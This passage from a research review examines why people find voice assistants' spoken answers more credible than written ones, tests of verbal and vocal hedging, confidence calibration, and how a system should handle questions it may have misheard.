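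The researchers asked human speakers to read neutrally, so the results may not carry over to a synthetic voice. If they do, a voice assistant could mention every risk that a written answer would and still leave listeners thinking that something is safer than readers would. The effect would also be strongest on unfamiliar subjects, which are the ones people most need to ask about.

Speech can affect choices as well as opinions. Reese (2023), in *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen*, describes experiments at Stanford in which people were more likely to follow a recommendation for a product such as a beer or a blender if they heard it than if they read it. The effect was small but consistent, and it occurred even with a synthetic voice. The messages were short and people chose soon after getting them, so the effect might not hold for long answers or delayed decisions.

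Voice shopping also makes options harder to compare, according to *Not-so Easy Listening*, which reports fifteen experiments. People who heard the options chose the recommended one more often than people who read them, but they put off choosing more often too. Some may therefore follow a spoken recommendation because it is hard to compare the alternatives from memory, and not because they find the voice convincing.

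### Why listeners may be less critical

One proposed cause is that a voice makes people behave as they would in conversation. Utz explains that people in conversation tend to assume that what they hear is true and do not ask for sources. *Believing Anthropomorphism* supports this idea, because its participants could reread every word and still rated answers as more accurate when a voice was added. Anderl and colleagues also found that people who felt more strongly that they were interacting with an intelligent being gave higher credibility ratings.

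But a voice can persuade people without seeming especially human. In Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav's *Recommendation Modality Affects Choice* (2019), 724 people heard recommendations or read them in handwriting. Participants thought the heard recommender was less human than the handwritten one, but they followed its recommendations more often. Anderl and colleagues' participants had about as strong a sense that an intelligent being was present with the text chatbot as with Alexa, so this feeling cannot explain why Alexa was more credible in the first experiment.

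Another possible cause is that speech disappears, so listeners can only spot a contradiction from memory. The Stanford researchers tested a version of this by showing written recommendations in which each word vanished soon after it appeared. Reese reports that people followed these as often as the spoken ones. The researchers think people feel an urge to act on words that are about to disappear. The experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly and kept the message in writing. But it tested product choices, and people may judge facts differently.

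Listening might also take more mental effort and leave less for criticism, but the evidence for this is weaker. Anderl and colleagues' listeners found the answers slightly harder to understand than readers did, but did not report a difference in effort. People who found answers harder to understand also tended to believe them less, which would make speech less credible. Geipel and colleagues point out that when earlier researchers gave readers of the same descriptions an extra mental task, it did not change how the readers felt about the technologies.

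Geipel and colleagues found more support for an explanation based on feelings. Listeners liked the new technologies more than readers did, which partly accounted for the difference in their ratings. Listeners also felt less absorbed in the task, so they may have given less weight to the disadvantages. But they were not consistently worse at recognising which risks and benefits the descriptions had mentioned.

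Gaiser and Utz did not measure any of these processes, so their experiments cannot show designers which ones to address. If the main problem is that listeners cannot reread, a transcript on their phone should help. If it is the human-like voice, a transcript may do little, and a more mechanical voice might work better. More than one cause may contribute, since the vanishing words point to the first explanation and *Believing Anthropomorphism* points to the second.

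### Experiments with little or no effect, or the opposite one

The experiments described so far used recordings or preset questions. In smaller studies where people questioned a language model themselves, the advantage of speech mostly disappears. In *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), 16 people asked GPT-4 about health by typing, by speaking to an Amazon Echo Dot, and by speaking to a simple robot, and they could ask follow-up questions. They trusted typed answers slightly more than those from the Echo Dot, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.628). They trusted the robot's answers significantly less than the typed ones.

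Sun and colleagues also interviewed the participants, most of whom said they trusted the text version most. Many were used to looking up health information in writing. One liked being able to go back to anything they had forgotten, and another said it was easy to get distracted while listening. *Interface Matters* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 20 people, whose trust in the same model's health information again varied with the interface.

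These samples are too small to contradict Gaiser and Utz. Sun and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, but the effect in the Yoursearch experiments was about half that size. They also asked how much people trusted the answers but did not plant false ones, so they could not test whether listeners missed more errors than readers did.

Tessitore et al. had one group use ChatGPT by text and another by speech for tasks based on stories. The groups did not differ significantly in how truthful they found ChatGPT or how much they doubted its accuracy. The speech group reported more trust in technology in general (p = 0.019), but this was one of nine questions. If the questions were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in six.

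Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, found that speech can make people more critical. In one experiment, 905 people imagined choosing a restaurant. Some saw a page from the review site Yelp that marked the hygiene grade as "Not Reported by Owner". Others heard Google Assistant explain that the owner had decided not to report it. The listeners were less willing to eat there and more likely to remember that the grade was missing. People who read the same exchange as a chat were more suspicious than those who saw the Yelp page but less suspicious than the listeners. Another experiment, about hiring a dog walker, used the same statement about missing references in speech and in writing and found the effect again.

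This seems to conflict with the finding that listeners ignored missing sources, but the Yoursearch speaker left the source out without comment, while Google Assistant told people that something was missing. Listeners may overlook an omission that goes unmentioned yet react strongly to one they are told about. An assistant could use this by saying aloud that it has no source for an answer.

But the admission might have less effect than the missing hygiene grade did. Gurney and colleagues think people became suspicious because they wondered why the owner was hiding the grade. An assistant that simply failed to find a source isn't hiding anything, so people have no motive to wonder about.

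The choice of voice may matter too, and the evidence on accents is mixed. *Believing Anthropomorphism* cites an experiment in which people invested more money with a system that had a standard southern British accent than with systems that had regional accents such as Liverpool's, but only when the system was giving them good returns. Some experiments with human speakers found that foreign accents made statements less believable, but others found no effect. American students who heard synthetic voices were slightly worse at telling true answers from false ones when the accent was British rather than American. This difference appeared in their ratings of how accurate the answers were, but not in their ratings of how believable the answers were. Gaiser and Utz's results come from Alexa's voice in German, so another voice might produce a larger effect or none.

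### Live conversation and real consequences

None of these experiments used a full-duplex model such as GPT-Live, which can respond in the middle of a user's sentence. Anderl et al. expect live conversation to strengthen the social part of the effect, because people would feel more strongly that they were talking to someone. But live conversation also lets people ask "Are you sure?", which might make them more critical. The studies by Sun et al. and Tessitore et al. are too small to settle this, and neither used a current voice model.

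Participants in the larger experiments also had no stake in the answers, because they had not chosen the questions and did not have to act on the advice about wolves. Someone with a real nosebleed might listen more carefully, or might be in too much of a hurry to question the answer. Gaiser and Utz note that people often do other things while using a smart speaker, so they may be less critical at home than in an experiment where listening was their only task. A high credibility rating also does not prove overreliance, which means accepting a wrong answer from an AI system, because a person may find an answer fairly believable and still look it up before acting.

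Gaiser continued this research in a doctoral thesis, defended in March 2026. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a summary of the thesis by her former institute, IWM, reports that people like the convenience of smart speakers but rarely question their answers. She suggests giving listeners interactive ways to verify what they hear, but warns that these will help only if people use them. In Anderl and colleagues' first experiment, only 44 of the 600 people recruited said they had looked up the information during the study, although they were already online. Listeners were no more or less likely to do so than readers.

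## Experiments with hedging in wording and in tone of voice

Few participants in the experiments above looked an answer up, so a warning has the best chance of reaching people if it is part of the answer. A voice assistant can use a verbal hedge, such as "I think", or a vocal hedge, such as a pause before the figure it is least sure of. Experiments on written answers suggest that careful wording helps people avoid mistakes. Vocal hedges change how sure a speaker sounds, but there is little evidence so far that they change what listeners decide.

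### What makes a speaker sound sure

*From Delays to Densities* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on human speech and reports that it largely agrees on the cues to a speaker's confidence. Confident speakers talk faster and louder, pause less often and more briefly, and let their pitch fall at the end of a sentence. Unsure speakers tend to end on a rise, as if asking a question. Listeners rely on the same cues when they judge how sure someone is. They also hear a lower voice as more confident, although the evidence is mixed on whether confident speakers lower their pitch.

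The cues also work in synthetic speech. The review cites a 2022 paper by Kirkland and colleagues, which looked at speaking rate, pitch and the placing of sounds such as "uh". Stokes and colleagues also ran two pilot studies, with 20 and 40 people, who ranked versions of a synthetic weather forecast from definite to vague. A question-like rise in pitch was the clearest sign of vagueness, followed by a delay and then a change in average pitch. Very short delays had little effect, and 55% of people in the first pilot ranked a version with a 10% change in pitch the same as one with no change. Combining several cues made the forecast sound vaguer.

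People often sound surer than they are. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) asked 20 people to complete sentences about Boston's public transport, or sentences that needed an unusual word such as "craven" or "spoffish". The speakers chose from a few options, read the sentence aloud and rated their own certainty from 1 to 5. Five listeners then rated how certain they sounded. The speakers' own ratings averaged 2.6 and the listeners' 3.5. Speakers sounded more than one point surer than they felt in 41% of the 600 recordings, and more than one point less sure in 8%. Pon-Barry and Shieber observed that some speakers "acted like radio broadcasters" and sounded very certain when they were not. Reading from a screen may have hidden some of their doubt, but voice models trained on such speech could also end up sounding too certain.

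Listeners also have to work out what the doubt is about. A forecaster can be quite sure that the chance of frost is 40%, and a confident voice suits that sentence. When someone guesses a shop's closing time, the time is fixed and only the speaker is unsure. Stokes and colleagues note that earlier experiments measured how confident a speaker sounded, not how certain the information was. A slow, low "forty per cent" could mean that frost is uncertain or that the speaker may have misread the chart. It could also mean that the number is important, because some cues that signal doubt also signal emphasis.

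### Deciding whether to salt an icy road

Stokes and colleagues tested whether hedges affect decisions by putting people in charge of an imaginary road maintenance company. Each participant received a $12,000 budget and 12 overnight forecasts. Salting the road cost $1,000, and leaving it unsalted on a freezing night cost $3,000. A one-in-three chance of losing $3,000 costs $1,000 on average, so the rational choice was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 33%. Participants earned a real bonus of five cents for every $1,000 left at the end.

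The forecast came as a chart, a paragraph or a recording. The paragraph and the recording gave the most likely low temperature, a range with a 50% chance of containing it, the coldest and warmest possibilities, and which side of the range was more likely. In the hedged versions, the most likely temperature "might" be around a certain figure and the range "could potentially" be wider. The hedged recording also had a 0.2-second pause before each number, and its numbers and hedges were slowed to about two-thirds of normal speed and lowered in pitch by 5%. The researchers made these changes with Speech Synthesis Markup Language, a set of tags that control the pauses, speed and pitch of computer-generated speech.

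In the first experiment, with 109 people, those who heard the forecast took more risks than those who read it. Listeners started salting only when the most likely temperature was about half a degree Fahrenheit below the point at which they should have started. For readers, the gap was 0.15 degrees or less. Listeners nevertheless gave their forecasts trust scores 9–17% higher than readers did. These scores combined ratings of clarity, accuracy and usefulness. Hedging made no detectable difference to decisions or trust.

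The second experiment had 396 participants and five versions of each form. The spoken versions ranged from plain words in a normal voice to hedged words with delays, slower speech and a question-like rise in pitch. Listeners' decisions did not differ significantly between the five versions (p = 0.850), and neither did their trust or their confidence in their decisions. Unlike in the first experiment, listeners did not take more risks than the other participants. Their average turning point was within 0.12 degrees of the ideal for every version, closer than the readers' average.

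Hedging appeared to matter in one comparison. When the researchers combined charts, text and speech from the first experiment and compared only the plain and hedged versions, the hedged forecasts led to more cautious decisions (p = 0.027). The spoken version changed both the wording and the delivery, so this result does not show that a hesitant voice alone makes people more cautious.

Those recordings all used one synthetic voice, so the same team ran a further experiment with six Microsoft voices, three female and three male, and 218 participants (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024, *Voicing Uncertainty*). Some participants saw only a chart. The others saw the chart without its temperature scale, plus a hedged paragraph or a hedged recording of the same words, so they had to get the numbers by reading or listening.

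Listeners again made risky decisions more often than the researchers would expect if the form of the forecast made no difference, but they also made overcautious ones more often. These errors largely cancelled out, so the listeners' average turning point was only 0.10 degrees from the ideal. Speech therefore seems to have made people less accurate, not just more daring. They may have lost track of the numbers, because each recording lasted about 30 seconds and contained five temperatures. Listeners could replay it, but in 69% of trials they played it only once, and only 12 people said they wrote the numbers down.

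The listeners were also more confident in their decisions than the readers, averaging 85.5 on a scale from 50 to 100, compared with 82.4 (p = 0.031), although the readers had the same words and made better decisions. Neither decisions nor trust differed significantly between the six voices. Voices that were high-pitched for their gender made people slightly more confident in their decisions, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

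| Experiment | People | Decisions after speech | Trust in the spoken forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Delays to Densities*, first | 109 | Riskier than with charts | Higher than for text or charts |
| *From Delays to Densities*, second | 396 | No riskier than with text or charts | Higher than for charts |
| *Voicing Uncertainty* | 218 | More risky and more overcautious | No significant difference |

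These results are discouraging for vocal hedging, but the forecasts were not a very good test of it. They stated the range of likely temperatures in numbers, which left little for a pause to add. A voice assistant usually gives one figure and no range, so its tone may be the only sign of doubt. The researchers kept to changes that a real product might use, and they acknowledge that larger ones might have had more effect. *Voicing Uncertainty* cannot measure the hedges' effect, because every recording had them.

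### "I'm not sure, but…" in written answers

The evidence on wording is stronger, although it comes from text. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Most participants also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from answers Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. Four of the answers shown were right and four were wrong. In two of the groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems…").

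| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Willingness to use it (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | Not applicable |

People who saw no AI answers were the most accurate, since the system was wrong half the time and most of this group searched the internet instead. Unhedged AI answers lowered accuracy, and first-person hedges recovered nearly all of that loss. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which were not statistically significant compared with unhedged answers.

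The hedges may have worked by making people more careful in general. The researchers had placed them at random, so they could not have shown people which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, accuracy was almost the same on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). People in that group also reported relying on their own internet search more often after a hedged answer (34.1%) than after an unhedged one (23.0%).

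Copilot's answers from 2023 are a poor guide to how often today's systems are wrong, but later work also finds that tone affects how closely people check an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 people one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Most explanations contained a planted error: a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the wording, using words such as "might" in the hedged version and "definitely" or "obvious" in the confident one.

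Participants detected 50.4% of errors in hedged explanations, 47.0% in neutral ones and 40.5% in confident ones. The wording barely changed how much they agreed with the verdict or said they trusted the system, so a company that only asked its users about trust would miss the effect on error detection.

The drop from neutral to confident wording was larger than the gain from neutral to hedged wording, which was small compared with the margin of error. Removing "definitely" may therefore help more than adding "might", and it also saves time in speech. Park and colleagues tested six models and found confident markers in roughly 35–50% of the models' explanations.

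Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot. People noticed only 39.4% of them, compared with 69.0% of contradictions and 66.3% of invented details. This is a concern for spoken answers, because designers shorten them by leaving things out.

It is unclear how well these results apply to spoken answers. Kim and colleagues' participants could follow links or open a search page as soon as they saw a hedge, which someone driving cannot do. The hedge also stayed on the screen, where they could reread it. But listeners cannot skip a hedge as easily as readers can. Kim and colleagues also replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with the hedge, so people could no longer copy the first word, and a spoken answer could open with a hedge in the same way. Park and colleagues leave tone of voice as an open question. Answering it would take an experiment that planted errors in spoken answers and varied the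 words and the voice separately.

### From a probability to a spoken sentence

To match its delivery to its confidence, a voice system would first need to estimate the probability that its answer is right. It could prompt the language model for a percentage, but the stated figures are often wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.27 for several models. The researchers reduced the error to between 0.005 and 0.032 with a correction based on questions whose answers they knew. For example, if a model was right only 70% of the time when it gave a figure of 90%, the correction would change 90% to 70%.

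Training can also make the stated percentage more accurate. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score, which penalises a model by the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose a model is right on 60% of one kind of question. If it always gives its confidence as 90%, the penalty is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, an average of 0.33. If it gives 60%, the penalties are 0.16 and 0.36, an average of 0.24. No other percentage gives a lower average, so training pushes the model towards an accurate figure.

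The next step is to choose a phrase that conveys this probability to listeners. Terranova and colleagues built a tool that predicts how much confidence people will perceive in a phrase by comparing it with similar phrases that people had already rated. Its predictions of the average rating were off by about 7.5 percentage points. Raters gave each English phrase a range about 23 points wide on average. Most listeners would therefore miss fine distinctions, so three or four clearly different phrases are probably enough.

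The system must then decide how to say the sentence. It could sound doubtful near the uncertain words, as people seem to do. Pon-Barry and Shieber trained software to classify how certain a speaker sounded. It was right 69% of the time when it used the sound of the whole sentence, and 75% when it also used the sound around the phrase that had caused the doubt. A voice assistant could, for example, slow down only for the doubtful figure.

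In a cascaded system, the developer can control the delivery with speech tags. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* also examines a special marker that a model writes when it is unsure during reasoning, and a program could convert this marker into a pause. In a speech-to-speech model, the developer may only be able to describe the desired delivery in a prompt.

Suppose someone asks when a pharmacy closes on Sunday, and the system's best answer is four o'clock. This is one way it could respond at three levels of confidence, with a delay borrowed from the road-salting experiments:

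| Probability that "four" is right | Words | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | "It closes at four." | Normal speed, with falling pitch |
| 70% | "I think it closes at four." | A 0.2-second pause before "four", which is slightly slower |
| 40% | "I'm not sure. It might be four, but call before you go." | A longer pause before "four", then normal speed for the advice |

When the assistant is 95% confident, the plain answer will be wrong one time in 20. Adding "I think" would cover those cases but make the answer sound like the 70% one. At 40% confidence, the answer is more likely to be wrong than right, so the listener needs a next step as well as a softer tone. The advice to call is sound whatever the closing time, so the assistant has no reason to sound hesitant when giving it. This version has 12 words instead of four and takes about five seconds.

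The cut-offs should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. For a medicine dose, even a 95% answer would need a prompt to check the label, and a 40% answer would be worse than none. The scheme leaves out the question-like rise in pitch because, in a live conversation, the user might think the assistant was asking them a question.

### How the scheme can fail

Careful wording and tone of voice cannot make up for a poor estimate of confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Lowering the reported confidence to correct for this helps little, because the assistant would then hedge every answer equally.

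A scheme that works in English may also fail in other languages. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assigned to the answer options. The two were about equally well calibrated in English, but in the African languages tested, the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for the probabilities.

Even when the estimate is perfect, translated hedges can give the wrong impression. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers perceived less confidence in the strongest phrases than speakers of the other six languages did. An accent can also lower trust, however reliable the answer is. In an exploratory part of *Voicing Uncertainty*, people gave lower trust ratings to forecasts in Indian and Kenyan accents than to those in British and American ones.

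Companies usually choose a voice for its personality and use it for every answer. Microsoft's catalogue describes one of the voices in *Voicing Uncertainty* as conveying "soft-spoken confidence, inspiring trust and reliability". A voice like that could make "it might be four" sound reassuring, and listeners would have to choose between the words and the tone. *From Delays to Densities* tested hedged words in a normal voice and plain words in a hesitant one, but neither mismatch changed people's decisions about the road.

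Users may want to control the pace themselves. ChatGPT's voice will slow down on request, as Bonifacic reports in *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to* (2026). When a user has asked for slow speech, a slow pace no longer indicates doubt, so the system would have to slow down further for a doubtful figure.

Developers can also add hesitation just to make a voice seem human. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) notes that researchers distinguish uncertainty, a speaker's state, from disfluencies, events in the speech such as "um". If an assistant says "um" before a fact it has good reason to believe, it understates its confidence, which is also a failure of honesty. If it does so often, users will probably learn to ignore the "um", even when the assistant is guessing. A slow connection can also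 create a misleading pause.

### The case against hedging

One objection to hedging is that people dislike an assistant that keeps expressing doubt. Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges lowered people's willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5, and one participant called it "very non-committal". According to the review in *From Delays to Densities*, hedges also make arguments seem weaker and their authors less credible. If users switch to a rival that always sounds sure, the honest assistant's hedges can no longer protect them.

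But hedging doesn't always reduce trust. The same review cites research in which people trusted hedged descriptions of medical studies more than unhedged ones, and other work in which moderate confidence was more persuasive than very high confidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the impersonal hedges did not make people less willing to use the system, although they did less to prevent mistakes. The first-person hedges appeared on a random half of the answers, so participants had reason to find them unhelpful.

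Another objection is that hedges make people doubt correct answers. They do, but the extent depends on which answers the assistant hedges. Suppose it gives 100 answers, 80 with a 95% chance of being right and 20 with a 50% chance. It should make about 14 mistakes, four in the first group and ten in the second. If it hedges only the 20 doubtful answers, it warns listeners about ten of the 14 mistakes and casts doubt on ten of the 86 correct answers. If it hedges all 100, it casts doubt on all 86 correct answers, and listeners still don't know which answers to check.

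That example also partly answers the complaint that listeners stop noticing caveats. A listener who hears one hedge in five answers has more reason to notice it than one who hears a hedge every time. But with enough repetition, listeners could still start ignoring even occasional hedges. Kim and colleagues' participants each saw only four hedges in about 20 minutes, whereas a family might hear several a day for years, so the experiment cannot show how long the extra care would last.

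A hedge can do harm, for instance by making someone hesitate to follow correct first-aid advice. A designer can reduce this risk by following the hedge with a clear next step, as in the pharmacy example. In an emergency, that step may matter more than any estimate of confidence.

### What OpenAI tells its models and developers

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency in the 29 October 2026 revision include being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. If "truthful" covers the overall impression an answer gives, this applies to tone of voice as well as wording, because a breezy delivery can hide a doubt that the words express.

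Earlier editions of OpenAI's Model Spec had more specific guidance. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines, along with an instruction to always use the selected preset voice. The two are compatible because a preset voice can still slow down or pause. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said the style guidance in an earlier edition aimed for clarity and usability in formats including voice conversations.

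Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that the 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec drops most of the style rules. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants its models to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The change may make little difference, since the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions for *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

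OpenAI's sample prompts for voice products are more concrete, but they include instructions both to keep every qualification and to sound confident. A developer could combine the two by asking the model to speak in a lively voice, but to slow down and say so when a fact is uncertain.

After their first experiment, Stokes and colleagues suggested that speech might work better alongside text or a chart. In *Voicing Uncertainty*, they paired speech with a chart, but listeners still made worse decisions than readers, perhaps because the chart had no temperature scale. Kim and colleagues recommend testing the exact wording with users before release, since changing "I'm not sure" to "It's not clear" weakened the effect.

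## Questions the system may have misheard

The pharmacy example left out the possibility that the assistant misheard the question. If the user asked about Saturday and the assistant heard "Sunday", "It closes at four" may be true of Sunday but not of Saturday. Hedging the closing time will not reveal that the assistant misheard the day.

Suppose a system has a 0.9 chance of hearing a question correctly and, if it does, a 0.9 chance of answering it correctly. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. A system that reports only its confidence in the answer will report 90% and be right about 81% of the time. The true figure may be slightly higher, because a misheard question sometimes gets the right answer by luck. If that happened with one misheard question in five, the total would be 83%.

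*A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues, 2023) collected 199 failures from 107 regular users. One user asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and heard the temperature in Marietta, Georgia. Another asked when a nearby Taco Bell closed, was told 1am, and drove there to find that it had closed at 11:30pm. Asking the user to repeat the question would have helped in the first case but not in the second, because the assistant had apparently heard the second question correctly.

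### Confidence scores from speech recognition

Speech recognition software compares several possible transcripts and returns the most probable one. Many products give developers a confidence score between 0 and 1 for that transcript or for each word, and some also list the alternatives. Like other confidence scores, these need to be calibrated.

In a cascaded system, the language model often receives only the speech recognizer's top transcript, so "fifteen" looks the same whether its confidence score was 0.55 or 0.99. A developer can prevent this by passing on the score or by including "fifty" as a possible alternative.

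A score for the whole sentence may not reveal an error in the one word that matters. The usual measure of recognition quality, the word error rate, has a similar weakness because it counts every error equally. It is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone asks "Is fifteen milligrams too much?" and the software writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen", the error rate is 20%. It is also 20% if the software makes the harmless mistake of writing "milligram" instead of "milligrams".

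The software also takes into account which words people are likely to say. Suppose 95% of people who ask about a certain medicine mention 15 milligrams and 5% mention 50, and the sound of a recording fits "fifty" twice as well as "fifteen". The weights are 0.95 × 1 for "fifteen" and 0.05 × 2 for "fifty", so the software would choose "fifteen" with about 90% confidence despite the sound. This helps most users, but it can make the software mishear the few who really are asking about an unusual dose.

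### Answering, restating or asking

A system that may have misheard a question can answer anyway, restate the question in its answer, or ask the user to clarify. The best choice depends on how likely the mistake is and how much harm it would do.

Let *p* be the probability that the system heard correctly. If it answers at once, the expected harm from mishearing is (1 − *p*) × the harm of a wrong answer. Asking always takes a few seconds and some of the user's patience, but a clear reply removes the risk of mishearing. The system should therefore ask when the expected harm from mishearing exceeds the burden of asking, which happens when *p* is below 1 − (burden of asking ÷ harm of a wrong answer). The risk that the system will answer a correctly heard question wrongly doesn't affect the comparison, because asking doesn't reduce it.

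Suppose that 15 milligrams is a normal dose of the medicine and 50 is dangerous. Assign a loss of 1 to asking and 1,000 to a wrong answer. If the probability *p* that the system heard correctly is 0.9, the expected loss from answering is 0.1 × 1,000, or 100. The system should ask, as it should whenever *p* is below 0.999. For a question about the weather, the loss from a wrong answer might be only 5, so the expected loss at the same *p* is 0.5 and the system should not ask.

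The direction of the error matters too. If the user said "fifty" and the system heard "fifteen", it may approve an overdose. If the user said "fifteen" and the system heard "fifty", it will warn against a normal dose, which might do 20 units of harm if a short delay isn't serious. At *p* = 0.97, the expected harm is 30 units for the reassurance and 0.6 for the warning. The system should ask before reassuring the user, but it can give the warning straight away.

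Restating is a compromise. The user in the Murrieta example could spot the mistake because the assistant named the wrong city. "It's 65 degrees" would have hidden it. But restating works only if the listener notices. The table below assumes that *p* is 0.9, restating costs 0.2 units, and 80% of listeners notice an error and spend 1 unit correcting it. The costs are invented, but they show how the best choice changes with the stakes:

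| Request | Cost if wrong | Answer at once | Restate in the answer | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play a song | 1 | **0.10** | 0.30 | 1 |
| Weather in a named town | 5 | 0.50 | **0.38** | 1 |
| Safety of a medicine dose | 1,000 | 100 | 20.28 | **1** |

Restating the dose is especially unreliable, because a listener can mistake "fifteen" for "fifty" just as the software can. Asking "Did you say fifteen milligrams?" has the same problem, since someone who said "fifty" may hear "fifty" and say yes. It is safer to ask "One-five or five-zero?"

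If asking leaves some chance *r* that the system still has the wrong dose, it should ask when (1 − *p* − *r*) × the harm of a wrong answer exceeds the inconvenience of asking. When *r* is as large as 1 − *p*, asking gains nothing, and the system should send the user to the label or a pharmacist instead.

### What mishearing does to trust

Baughan and colleagues also had 268 people imagine that an assistant they had used before had made various mistakes. After each one, participants rated their confidence, from 0 to 100, that the assistant was generally capable of responding accurately:

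| Failure | Confidence in the assistant's ability |
|---|---|
| The request was ambiguous and the assistant chose the wrong meaning | 62.6 |
| The assistant started up when nobody had called it | 57.9 |
| It cut the user off | 48.7 |
| It failed to understand, for example saying "Sorry, I don't know that" | 45.3 |
| It gave wrong information | 44.0 |
| It misheard the words | 42.3 |
| It went on listening after the user had finished | 38.5 |

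Mishearing did about as much damage as wrong information, with no statistically significant difference between them. People were most forgiving when the failure came from ambiguity, and they tended to blame themselves for it. For example, someone asked the age of the fighter Johnny Walker and was told when the whiskey company was founded.

Failing to understand also lowered participants' confidence about as much as giving wrong information did. A company that looked only at these ratings would have little reason to let its assistant admit that it had not understood. But participants' confidence that the assistant would not harm its users was lowest after wrong information.

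The scenarios were imaginary, and participants did not rate an assistant that had made no mistake, so the figures show which failures are worse but not how much each one reduces trust. No scenario included a well-timed clarifying question, so the survey does not show how asking one affects trust. In Baughan and colleagues' interviews, people often stopped using the assistant for the task that had gone wrong, then tried again once simpler tasks had restored their trust.

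### Unequal errors across accents and dialects

Speech recognition makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects than with others, partly because its training recordings contain fewer examples of them. Modest differences in accuracy per word add up over a sentence. If software gets each word right 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it transcribes a ten-word question perfectly about 60% of the time. At 85% per word, that falls to about 20%. Many of the errors will be harmless, but speakers whose words are recognized less accurately are more likely to encounter a harmful one.

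An average confidence score can hide differences in how accurately the system hears different users. Suppose it hears 95% of questions correctly from nine-tenths of its users and 75% from the rest, for an overall figure of 93%. If the system assumes 93% for everyone, it is well calibrated on average but overconfident by 18 points for the smaller group. It will also check with those users too rarely. In the weather example, the system should ask when *p* is below 0.8, but it would not ask the smaller group because it assumes 93% for them instead of 75%.

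Confidence scores that reflect each speaker's real error rate would fix the calibration, but the smaller group would then have to answer more clarifying questions. Some of them also have few other ways to check an answer, as a later section explains. Improving the recogniser would help this group more than changing when the system asks for clarification.

Only one of the 12 people Baughan and colleagues interviewed mentioned trouble with accents, but all 12 were native English speakers. One interviewee who had asked for songs in other languages concluded that the assistant had "no ability to understand me in a different language".

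### Recordings that do not contain the answer

A system can understand a question and still lack the audio it needs to answer. For example, someone might ask what delivery date a caller gave in a voicemail when the caller gave none. Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?*, tested such cases with recorded passages and typed questions, so no errors could come from mishearing the question.

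The study started with 100 questions about passages read aloud by a synthetic voice. The audio stated the answers to 30 questions, implied the answers to another 30, and gave no answers to the other 40. The study tested Qwen2-Audio, which takes in sound directly, and a cascade that combined the Whisper recogniser with a text model, Qwen2.5. Each system answered with a plain prompt and with one that told it to say when the audio did not provide the information.

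With the plain prompt, Qwen2-Audio answered 37 of the 40 unanswerable questions, for instance naming Johann Gutenberg as the printer of Luther's 1521 writings. The added instruction reduced this to seven, but the model then refused 37 of the 60 questions it should have answered. With the instruction, the cascade answered only one unanswerable question and refused four answerable ones. Its transcript came from the same audio, so the recordings evidently contained enough information to show that an answer was missing, and Qwen2-Audio's problem seemed to be reasoning rather than hearing.

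Nesterenko and colleagues then repeated the test with 376 questions about passages read by 40 people. This time, crowdworkers had written the unanswerable questions to look answerable. The cascade's advantage disappeared:

| Test | System | Prompt | Answered an unanswerable question | Refused an answerable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice, 100 questions | Qwen2-Audio | Plain | 92.5% | 6.7% |
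| | Qwen2-Audio | Told to abstain | 17.5% | 61.7% |
| | Cascade | Plain | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| | Cascade | Told to abstain | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Human voices, 376 questions | Qwen2-Audio | Plain | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| | Qwen2-Audio | Told to abstain | 69.8% | 0.7% |
| | Cascade | Plain | 87.2% | 0.7% |
| | Cascade | Told to abstain | 67.7% | 11.3% |

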